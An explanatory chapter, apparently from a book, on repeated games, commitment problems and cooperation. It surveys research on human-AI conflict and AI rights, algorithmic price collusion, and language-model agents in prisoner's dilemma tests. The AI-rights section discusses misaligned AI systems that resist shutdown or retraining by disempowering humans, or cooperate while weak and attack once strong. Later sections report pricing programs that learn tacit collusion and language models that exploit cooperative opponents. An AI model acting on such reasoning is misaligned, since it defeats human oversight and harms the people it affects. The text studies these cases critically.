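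The speed of the change matters too. If the chance fell from 80 to 20 percent by one point per round, the declining side would lose so little in each round that the round's income would always be enough to compensate it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie three causes of war that seem different. The first is preventive war, as in the example, and the second is a first-strike advantage. If two equal sides share the 10, each gets 5. If they fight on equal terms, each can expect 4.5, but a side that attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning and can expect 5.4. Each side therefore prefers peace to a war on equal terms but does better still by attacking first. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition doesn't help because the fight ends the relationship. The third cause is a dispute over something that affects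 future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so that conceding it would make the opponent stronger.

Powell describes another mechanism, in which peace itself is expensive. If each side in the example must spend 0.1 per round to deter the other, peace costs them 2 in total, while a fight that made these defences unnecessary would destroy only 1.

Powell argues that misjudgement can't explain every war. He notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides should have known each other's strength fairly well. In the 1930s, Britain grew more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. This evidence shows that the informational explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that shifting power explains what it leaves out. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to a gap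 in Fearon's and Powell's models, which predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow. Monteiro and Debs consider Germany and Japan in the Second World War to be weak, rising states that went to war anyway.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In the cases so far, both sides have known what the future holds. When they don't, waiting can be valuable because it lets them learn more before doing something they can't undo.

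Suppose an owner can leave for a job that pays 0.8 per round, but she can never come back. If she stays, the relationship will turn out to pay either 1.2 or 0.2 per round, with equal probability, and she will know which after one round. At δ = 0.9:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) | 8 |
| Stay for good | 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) | 7 |
| Stay one round, then choose | 0.7 + 0.9 × (12 + 8) / 2 | 9.7 |

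If she had to decide once and for all, she should leave. But she loses only 0.1 on average by staying for one round, and she can then keep the relationship if it turns out well or leave if it doesn't. The difference of 1.7 between waiting and leaving now is the *option value* of waiting.

How much she gains by waiting depends on when the news arrives. If it takes n rounds, waiting is worth 7 + 3 × 0.9^n, which is more than 8 if n is at most 10. If the chance to leave might disappear after the first round, waiting is better only when the probability of this is below 63 percent. But if she could return later and would hear the news anyway, she should take the job for a round first, which would be worth 9.8.

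A fight is hard to undo, so uncertainty about the other side can be a reason to postpone it. A side that is losing power has a reason to fight sooner, because its option to fight loses value every round.

### Cooperating only while weak

Waiting can also suit a party that intends to defect. In the bargaining example, a side with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect 1.8 from fighting now. If its chance will be 80 percent next round, waiting to fight is worth at least 0.9 × 7.2, or about 6.5. That gives it a strong reason to stay peaceful for now, whatever it plans to do later.

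A partner's good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when strong. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist who will defect as soon as this pays. Both types cooperate while defection is unprofitable, so after a hundred rounds of cooperation under those conditions, the probability that the partner is reliable is still 50 percent. The profit-seeking owner in Kreps and colleagues' model similarly imitates tit-for-tat while defection is unprofitable.

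Better evidence comes from occasions when an opportunist would have behaved differently. If opportunists take one in five chances to cheat unobserved, a partner who passes up ten such chances is about 90 percent likely to be reliable. But this inference fails if an opportunist suspects a test, and resisting small temptations may reveal little about how someone would respond to a very large one.

### Trade between humans and AI systems

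Several recent papers apply these arguments to future AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want. Under current law such a system is a company's property, and the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system has reason to prevent this by disempowering humans first.

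They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0, a thousand times the filling stations' payoffs. Repetition can't sustain peace here, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate.

A contract not to attack would not help either, since after an attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce and gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

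That count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but no number of trades is enough unless δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, trading for ever is worth only 300. A δ of 0.9994 may be realistic if the two sides trade a hundred times a day, since that is a discount of about 6 percent a day. But the payoffs are invented, and the argument depends on how much trade is worth compared with what an attack could seize.

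Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than attacking. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack, trading is the better choice only when its total value is at least 6,000. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more. They also suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while humans could still exploit these systems instead, because giving up that advantage would be a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

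In a review cited as evidence that trade promotes peace, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In an experiment by Jha and Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The people and states in these studies continued to need each other, which may not be true of humans and AI systems.

### If AI systems keep growing stronger

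An AI system might trade peacefully while it needs humans, use the proceeds to become more powerful, and then attack. If both sides could foresee when this would happen, the date would act as a known last round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the danger but reply that without rights such a system would attack anyway, so at worst trade delays the conflict. They accept that the delay could make the conflict more destructive. Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is practically certain without rights.

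They also propose ways to keep the balance of power from shifting too far. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Humans could invest in defences, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time or a way to cripple chip production in an emergency.

Humans might also want to attack AI systems before those systems become too strong. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts avoid this problem because they benefit both sides. But peace also benefited both sides in the bargaining example, and the stronger side still attacked when its chance of winning was about to fall from 80 to 20 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, peace would be possible only if fighting destroyed at least 34 percent of the total value. Trade can therefore stop a preventive attack if its gains are large and both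 sides expect them to last.

Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade between humans and AI systems could last a long time, even if AI systems become better than humans at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI system short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. This fails if the AI is short of something humans need to live, such as energy, because it would then do better to take the energy and let them starve.

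Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether humans would be better off with AI than before it, assuming nobody fights. In the model, humans and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources, which AI makes more productive. If AI makes the resources five times as productive, humans need a fifth of them to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up that share in exchange for their help only if it would otherwise lose more than a fifth of its output. Once the AI doesn't need their help at all, humans can stay as well off as before only if they can destroy more than a fifth of its output or if it cares enough about their welfare.

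Mohseni assumes that humans will lose this leverage, but new kinds of work might keep AI systems dependent on humans. Mohseni also cites a 2024 argument by Barnett that an AI system that does not need humans has less reason to harm them.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. Even a misaligned AI system much stronger than humans may stop short of taking everything, for several reasons:

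- Humans may still be able to punish it.
- If they can't, they may be able to leave for a rival AI system, so taking too much now would reduce its future income.
- If they can't leave, a patient system still gains by taking only part of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat would.
- If the system has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to survive, which gives it a reason to pay in advance for what it wants.

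Thompson finds that humans do worse at each step, but that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI system is impatient and humans can neither punish nor escape it. The system's patience and humans' ability to escape offer little protection if it has more use for the land and energy that humans live on than for what they will produce in future.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their *weights* (the learned numbers that determine how they behave) and the computers they need. One objection is that a superintelligent system would have no reason to respect the deal once it had these rights. *Against Coercion* replies that the rights would also protect AI systems from each other. But this may not deter a system or coalition strong enough to defeat all the others.

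According to the same paper, the main reason an AI system would try to take over is that humans can turn it off. In Mohseni's and Thompson's models, the ability to impose costs helps protect humans. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile these views by arguing that AI systems could have rights, including due process, without making emergency shutdown any less safe or feasible. Such rights would reassure an AI system only if it expected humans to follow due process even when they could gain by ignoring it, which is again a commitment problem.

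## Learning algorithms in dilemmas and in pricing

The owners so far have chosen a strategy or copied one that others used. Software can instead find a strategy by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying moves and repeating those that bring higher payoffs. It needs no information about g, ℓ or the other player's motives. But it has to experiment, and a neighbour can't tell an experimental low price from a defection. If the neighbour uses learning software too, each program's best move keeps changing as the other's strategy changes. No general theorem guarantees that their strategies will stabilise or reach an equilibrium.

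### One update at a time

*Q-learning*, a simple and popular method, keeps a table with one entry for each move in each situation. The entry estimates the discounted total that will follow from making that move now and the best known moves afterwards. After each round, the program changes only the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × best entry in the next situation)

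The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose a program sets the price at one filling station and remembers both of last week's prices, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. For weeks after both prices were high, its table has 20 for going high again and 22 for going low. It goes low and earns 5. The neighbour will now retaliate, and the program's best entry for that situation is 10. The entry for going low becomes

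0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 21.2

If the other entries stay the same, two more experiences like this reduce this entry to 19.8, and the program then switches to the high price. It can learn to retaliate in the same way. If a neighbour who has undercut it returns to the high price only after a week in which both charge the low price, charging the low price that week earns more than charging the high one, and the table will come to reflect this.

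A program that cannot observe past prices has only two entries, one for each price. Its situation next week is the same whichever price it sets now, so the last part of the formula gives neither price an advantage. Because the low price earns more this week whatever the neighbour does, its entry overtakes the other after enough experiments, and the program defects.

But it may not experiment enough. Suppose two programs without memory have both charged the high price for so long that its entry has reached 30, while the entry for the low price is still 15. One experiment with the low price raises that entry to only 16.7. If the neighbour keeps its price high, it takes 21 experiments for the low price's entry to overtake the high price's. If the programs stop experimenting before then, they don't learn that undercutting is more profitable, and both stations keep their prices high indefinitely,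 even though neither would retaliate against a price cut.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learners in this game, varying how they experimented and how they stored their estimates. Most reinforcement learning research at the time dealt with a single learner or avoided games with mixed motives. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that pairs of independent learners usually ended up defecting, which they consider consistent with the earlier work. Their learners could respond to the previous round, so memory makes learned cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

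### Allowing for the other's learning

An independent learner changes its strategy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the other player's strategy stayed the same. In *opponent shaping*, a learner also accounts for how its own strategy affects what the other player will learn. Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, LOLA, is an example. If V₁(x, y) is the first player's payoff from strategies x and y, an independent learner adjusts x to raise V₁(x, y). LOLA adjusts x to raise V₁(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the other player's next learning step. That step depends on x because x affects which changes to y would raise the other player's payoff.

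Suppose one owner goes high with probability 0.5 each week. His neighbour always goes low after he went low, and goes high with probability 0.5 after he went high. Should she raise this second probability to 0.6? Assume that he learns by changing his own probability by 0.2 times the slope of his average profit:

| Her probability of going high after he did | Slope of his profit | His probability after one learning step | Her average profit after that step |
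|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 2.98 |

An independent learner would reward him less often, because it treats his behaviour as fixed, and in that case extra rewards would only cost her money. A shaping learner rewards him more often, because he then learns to cooperate faster.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat. A LOLA learner also earned more than an independent learner when the two played each other. But LOLA's look-ahead assumes the other player is an independent learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each learner assumes it can shape the other without adapting in turn.

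In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without building in assumptions about how the other player learns. They trained neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which it was facing. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against another learner, or were told which opponent they faced, they ended up defecting against each other.

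Further experiments suggest why variety matters:

1. A learner that meets many different strategies learns to work out what its opponent is doing and adapt during the game.
2. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. A new learner trained against a frozen copy of it learned to take the larger share.
3. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

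Two fixed extortion strategies would earn only the mutual-defection payoff against each other. These learners did better because they also adapted. However, every opponent in the training pool was either a similar learner or a fixed strategy that based each move only on the previous round, so it is unclear whether the learners would cooperate with people or with programs trained differently.

Shaping can also lead to exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to shape opponents that differed in how cooperative they were at the start. The models reduced their own cooperation faster against the more cooperative opponents and ended up cooperating less with them. They cooperated more with uncooperative opponents at first, but only until they could exploit them.

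*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a newer method called Advantage Alignment, which can handle more than two players and incomplete information. Roughly, it makes a learner more inclined to benefit others after things have gone well for it and to harm them after things have gone badly, which builds something like reciprocity into the learning rule.

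### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered the previous period's prices. With two firms, there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program's table has 3,375 entries, one for each price it could choose after each pair. The programs chose at random at first and gradually experimented less. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

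The programs did not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in their main experiment and measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (the single-round equilibrium) to 100 percent (a monopoly).

| Simulated market | Average profit on this scale |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
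| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, δ reduced to 0.35 | 16% |

High profits alone do not show that the programs had learned to retaliate. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and did not value future profits. Retaliation cannot deter such learners, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they failed to learn the best strategy, as the two stuck programs above did.

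To test whether their own programs retaliated, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The other program cut its price in response, and prices gradually returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. From a common starting price of 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. This retaliation made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

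After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This pattern fits punishment better than a simple drift back to normal prices. The programs never learned grim trigger, presumably because one experimental price cut would have trapped them in a price war.

Two other checks support the same conclusion. Without memory, the programs earned only slightly more than they would have in the single-round equilibrium. In about half of the sessions with memory, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's as long as neither deviated. In the rest, a program could usually have gained very little by changing its strategy. But the programs rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so some of their threats were not worth carrying out.

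### Training time and exploration

The main objection to these simulations is that learning takes far too long. With typical settings, a session lasted about 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms changed prices every five minutes. No real shop could afford that much experimenting either, since the formula for exploration implies that about two thirds of prices in the main experiment were still random after 100,000 periods. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, add that competitors could easily exploit such programs, citing work by den Boer and colleagues and by Rocher and colleagues.

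Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. To test the second idea, they paired trained programs with new partners and turned off random experimentation. Average profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the scale, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with their old partner. Profit then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore helps, though the programs still need time to learn to coordinate. All the re-matched programs used the same learning method, and firms that buy different software may find coordination harder.

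### Language models as pricing agents

A language model can set prices without special training. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to run two competing firms for 300 periods in the same kind of simulated market. In each period, the model received prices and its own firm's results from up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The firms could communicate only through their prices.

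Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the model should not do anything that undermined profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the single-round equilibrium, but the first led to higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

The models' notes suggest that avoiding retaliation was part of the reason. Of more than 88,000 sentences in the notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because such sentences were rare, Fish and colleagues also tested whether they affected prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had the model set its price again. The price rose by about 5 percent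 of the monopoly markup on average. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

The evidence for actual retaliation is weaker. With the first set of instructions, when one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by only about 1 cent in the next period. With the second set, the response was about 0.2 cents. When firms with different instructions competed, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. This gives little reason to think that the rival punished it effectively, although it might have earned even more with the other instructions.

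Telling the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed average prices, which went from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction should have made it more willing to undercut, as a lower δ would, but its notes mentioned price wars more often. A language model may therefore keep prices high because it has learned to treat price wars as bad, without calculating whether a price cut would be profitable. This would be a different cause of high prices from learned retaliation or Q-learning that stopped too early.

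In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the single-round equilibrium and 1.92 under a monopoly. Profits were about 43 percent of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level, well below the figure for GPT-4. More capable models may therefore still charge high prices, but this comparison is no evidence that they collude better.

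Language models can also soften competition in ways other than setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the markets between them. Fish and colleagues also found that when instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, language models in repeated auctions bid well below what the item was worth to them.

### German petrol stations

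Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins. They had no record of which stations adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

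Stations that adopted pricing algorithms might have differed from the others in ways that also affected their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A decision made for a whole chain is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

Adopting pricing software raised margins, but only for gas stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, an early version of the study by Assad and colleagues found that average margins did not change when only one station adopted the software but rose 28 percent when both did. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Clark and Ershov, two of the economists involved, conclude that the software "may have softened competition".

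The data do not show how it did so. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have settled on high prices without discovering that undercutting was profitable. Speed alone could also help keep prices high, because if a station can match a price cut within minutes, its rival gains little by undercutting, even if neither program learns anything. Telling these explanations apart would require access to the software or a test such as a forced price cut.

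### Testing the software

Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, and the programs in these experiments made none. Calvano and colleagues think authorities have tolerated collusion without communication partly because it seemed very difficult for people to achieve. They suggest that authorities could now demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a simulation of the firm's market, which is impossible with a human manager.

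Forcing one program to cut its price would show whether high prices depend on retaliation. If the other program doesn't respond, customers still pay too much, but a rival that discovers this can gain by undercutting it. If the other program retaliates effectively, undercutting is unprofitable, and competition alone is less likely to lower prices.

US senators introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, warned companies that they cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody understands their pricing technology, and that blaming the model is not compliance.

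It is harder to say what a company using a language model should do. A ban on instructions to collude would not have covered any of the instructions in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments. Asking the model is no safeguard either. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. An authority testing such a system would need the exact instructions as well as the model, since a few harmless-looking words can change the price.

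## Language-model agents in repeated games

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents were ordinary language models not trained to set prices. Researchers have tested similar models on the prisoner's dilemma and other standard games, partly to find out whether they cooperate when, according to the theory, cooperation should benefit them.

### How a test works

Before each round, a program sends the model a prompt with the payoffs, the model's goal, the moves so far and usually something about how long the game will last. The model replies, often with reasoning, and the program looks for a move in the reply. The program then adds both players' moves to the history and sends the next prompt. The opponent can be a fixed strategy, a copy of the model or a different model. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, uses ten-round games with the filling stations' payoffs. Each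 model plays against tit-for-tat, random moves, a permanent cooperator, a permanent defector and another agent set up the same way.

The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model that it and "the SAME other player" will each choose blue or yellow over many rounds. If both choose blue, each gets 3 points, and if both choose yellow, each gets 1. If they differ, the player who chose yellow gets 4 and the other gets 0. The prompt uses colours to hide the name of the game. Because the purpose is to imitate people, it also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to compute the best strategy. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the model would do without that instruction.

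Hiding the game's name may not be enough, because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and a model may recognise the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four games and found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because it is common in their training data. A model that plays tit-for-tat may therefore be repeating a well-known answer without having worked out that the strategy raises its payoff.

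Many prompts tell the model to maximise its own points. Without this instruction, a model might cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's points, and the game would not really be a prisoner's dilemma. But a test that includes the instruction measures only how well the model pursues that goal, not what it would do for a user who wanted something else.

The prompt determines which theory applies. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with backward induction, which predicts no cooperation. But the prompts never told the models when the game would end, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium, as a later correction explains.

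### Earlier models

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models play short repeated games. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving. After the other player defected once, it defected permanently, even if that player went back to cooperating. In a game where players do well by taking turns, GPT-4 could predict the other player's alternating moves when asked, but it did not act on the prediction.

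Fontana and colleagues got a different impression from Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that these models played 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random and defected at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as people typically do, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the models as especially forgiving.

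Groups of language-model agents did worse. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, most groups failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also reports self-defeating overuse by such groups.

Newer models cooperate much less in a single round when the prompt tells them to maximise their own points, but many still cooperate when the rules make it worthwhile. CoopEval provides the broadest comparison of such rules.

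### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues used four dilemmas. One is a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, and another is a public goods game in which each of three players can contribute 1 to give everyone 0.5. In the trust game, the first player can make an investment that helps both only if the second shares the returns. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each therefore wants to undercut the other by a dollar, which leads both down to $2.

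The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Every possible combination played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each player was prompted to maximise its own total points.

In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected. Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others, but here the newer models without reasoning defected too. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

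The experiment then changed the rules in five ways:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability δ = 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **A simple reputation system.** Players change partners every round and see what happened in each new partner's recent games.
- **A fuller reputation system.** They also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **A mediator.** Players can let a third party move for them, according to a rule that everyone knows.
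- **A contract.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

A suitable mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and is better if the other player also delegates. Under a suitable contract, anyone who defects on a cooperator gives that player 1.5 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. The models had to invent the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

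Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all these rules except the simple reputation system. Suppose a single-round game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that is better for every player. A mediator or a contract then makes the payoffs of the better outcome achievable in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller reputation system do the same if δ is high enough. The proofs use versions of grim trigger, in which any deviation brings back the worse equilibrium. For the simple reputation system, and for records that go back only a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar result for Nash equilibrium. Unconditional defection remains an equilibrium under all the rules, so the theorem does not predict that players will cooperate.

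The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation system | 0.32 | Not calculated |
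| Fuller reputation system | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best, but unlike repetition, they need an outsider to enforce payments or carry out moves. Repetition scored 0.59, partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

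Selection raised the score for repetition because models that cooperated with each other earned more and became more common. No model changed its behaviour in this simulation, so the 0.99 describes what could happen if users switched to the highest-scoring models. It doesn't show that the original models would learn to cooperate.

Under the reputation systems, the models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in their last game. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little reward. Duffy and Ochs found similar trouble among students who changed partners and saw only limited information about each partner's past.

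Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave for their moves. The most common were the model's own payoff and equilibrium reasoning, which suggests that the models cooperated out of self-interest, as instructed in the prompt. But the reasons a model gives may not determine its move.

### Does the chance of another round matter?

If the models cooperate because of future rounds, changing δ should change how much they cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed. They note that Pal and colleagues had found the same in a separate study of five language models.

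This is surprising, but it doesn't contradict the basic theory, because with g = 1 grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any δ of at least 0.5, which includes all three values. The theory of strategic uncertainty does imply more cooperation as δ rises, since SizeBAD, the lowest chance of a cooperative partner that makes cooperating worthwhile, falls from 0.43 at δ = 0.7 to 0.11 at δ = 0.9. For experienced people, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates would imply roughly 35 percentage points more cooperation at the higher value. If most of the models already cooperated at 0.7, their cooperation may have had less room to increase. A much better test would be a δ of 0.3, at which cooperation can't be an equilibrium in this game.

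The results for reputation are harder to reconcile with any theory, because the models cooperated more when δ was lower.

*Coopshift* (2026) tested more directly how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. It gave models the same invented history of a game and asked for a single move in round 41. In one prompt, it told them the game would end after this round. In the other, it told them there was a 99 percent chance of another round, moves would be visible in later rounds, and the goal was to maximise long-run points. The second prompt led to more cooperation in a game about a shared resource but less in the traveller's dilemma, where models made lower claims. It made little difference on average in a public goods game. Because the second prompt changed several things at once, even the increase in cooperation may not be due to the high chance of another round.

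### When a longer memory hurts

In the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues, remembering more rounds helped players cooperate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that it often makes language models cooperate less. They had copies of seven open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, play the same four kinds of dilemma as in CoopEval. After each round, the game continued with 99 percent probability, up to 500 rounds, and the models knew this. The prompt showed them between 0 and 80 past rounds.

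With no history, the models mostly defected. They usually cooperated most with a short history of up to five rounds, and a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 visible rounds | With 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
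| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection starts a round of retaliation, and that the record of it stays in the prompt for a long time when the history is long but soon drops out when the history covers only two rounds. Cooperation largely recovered when they replaced the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, which supports this explanation and shows that the content of the history must matter, not only its length. CoopEval found no such effect under repetition, but it compared only two, three and four visible rounds.

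Models that kept cooperating also wrote more about the future and less about past moves and risks. To test whether this reasoning affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may just have learned to cooperate. The paper is also inconsistent about Mistral-7B. It lists the model as a steady cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but elsewhere says that longer memory reduced its cooperation in every game.

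Cooperation often fell less when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. *Coopshift* reports that post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, strengthens the harmful effect of memory.

### Providers, generations and the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are not directly comparable because nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, once under each set of conditions. The other 16 also played against each other and repeated each game five times. Affonso's totals are also inconsistent, since the two parts of the experiment reportedly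 contain about 58,000 games and the dataset about 52,000.

Comparisons among the 16 models are more reliable, and they still show large differences. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for 3 Flash. A company that updates the model behind its purchasing agent could therefore find that the agent negotiates very differently. Affonso suggests that the developers' training methods explain the differences, but the experiment cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

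The prompts gave the length of the game as ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in response to the opponent's previous move and in the final round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

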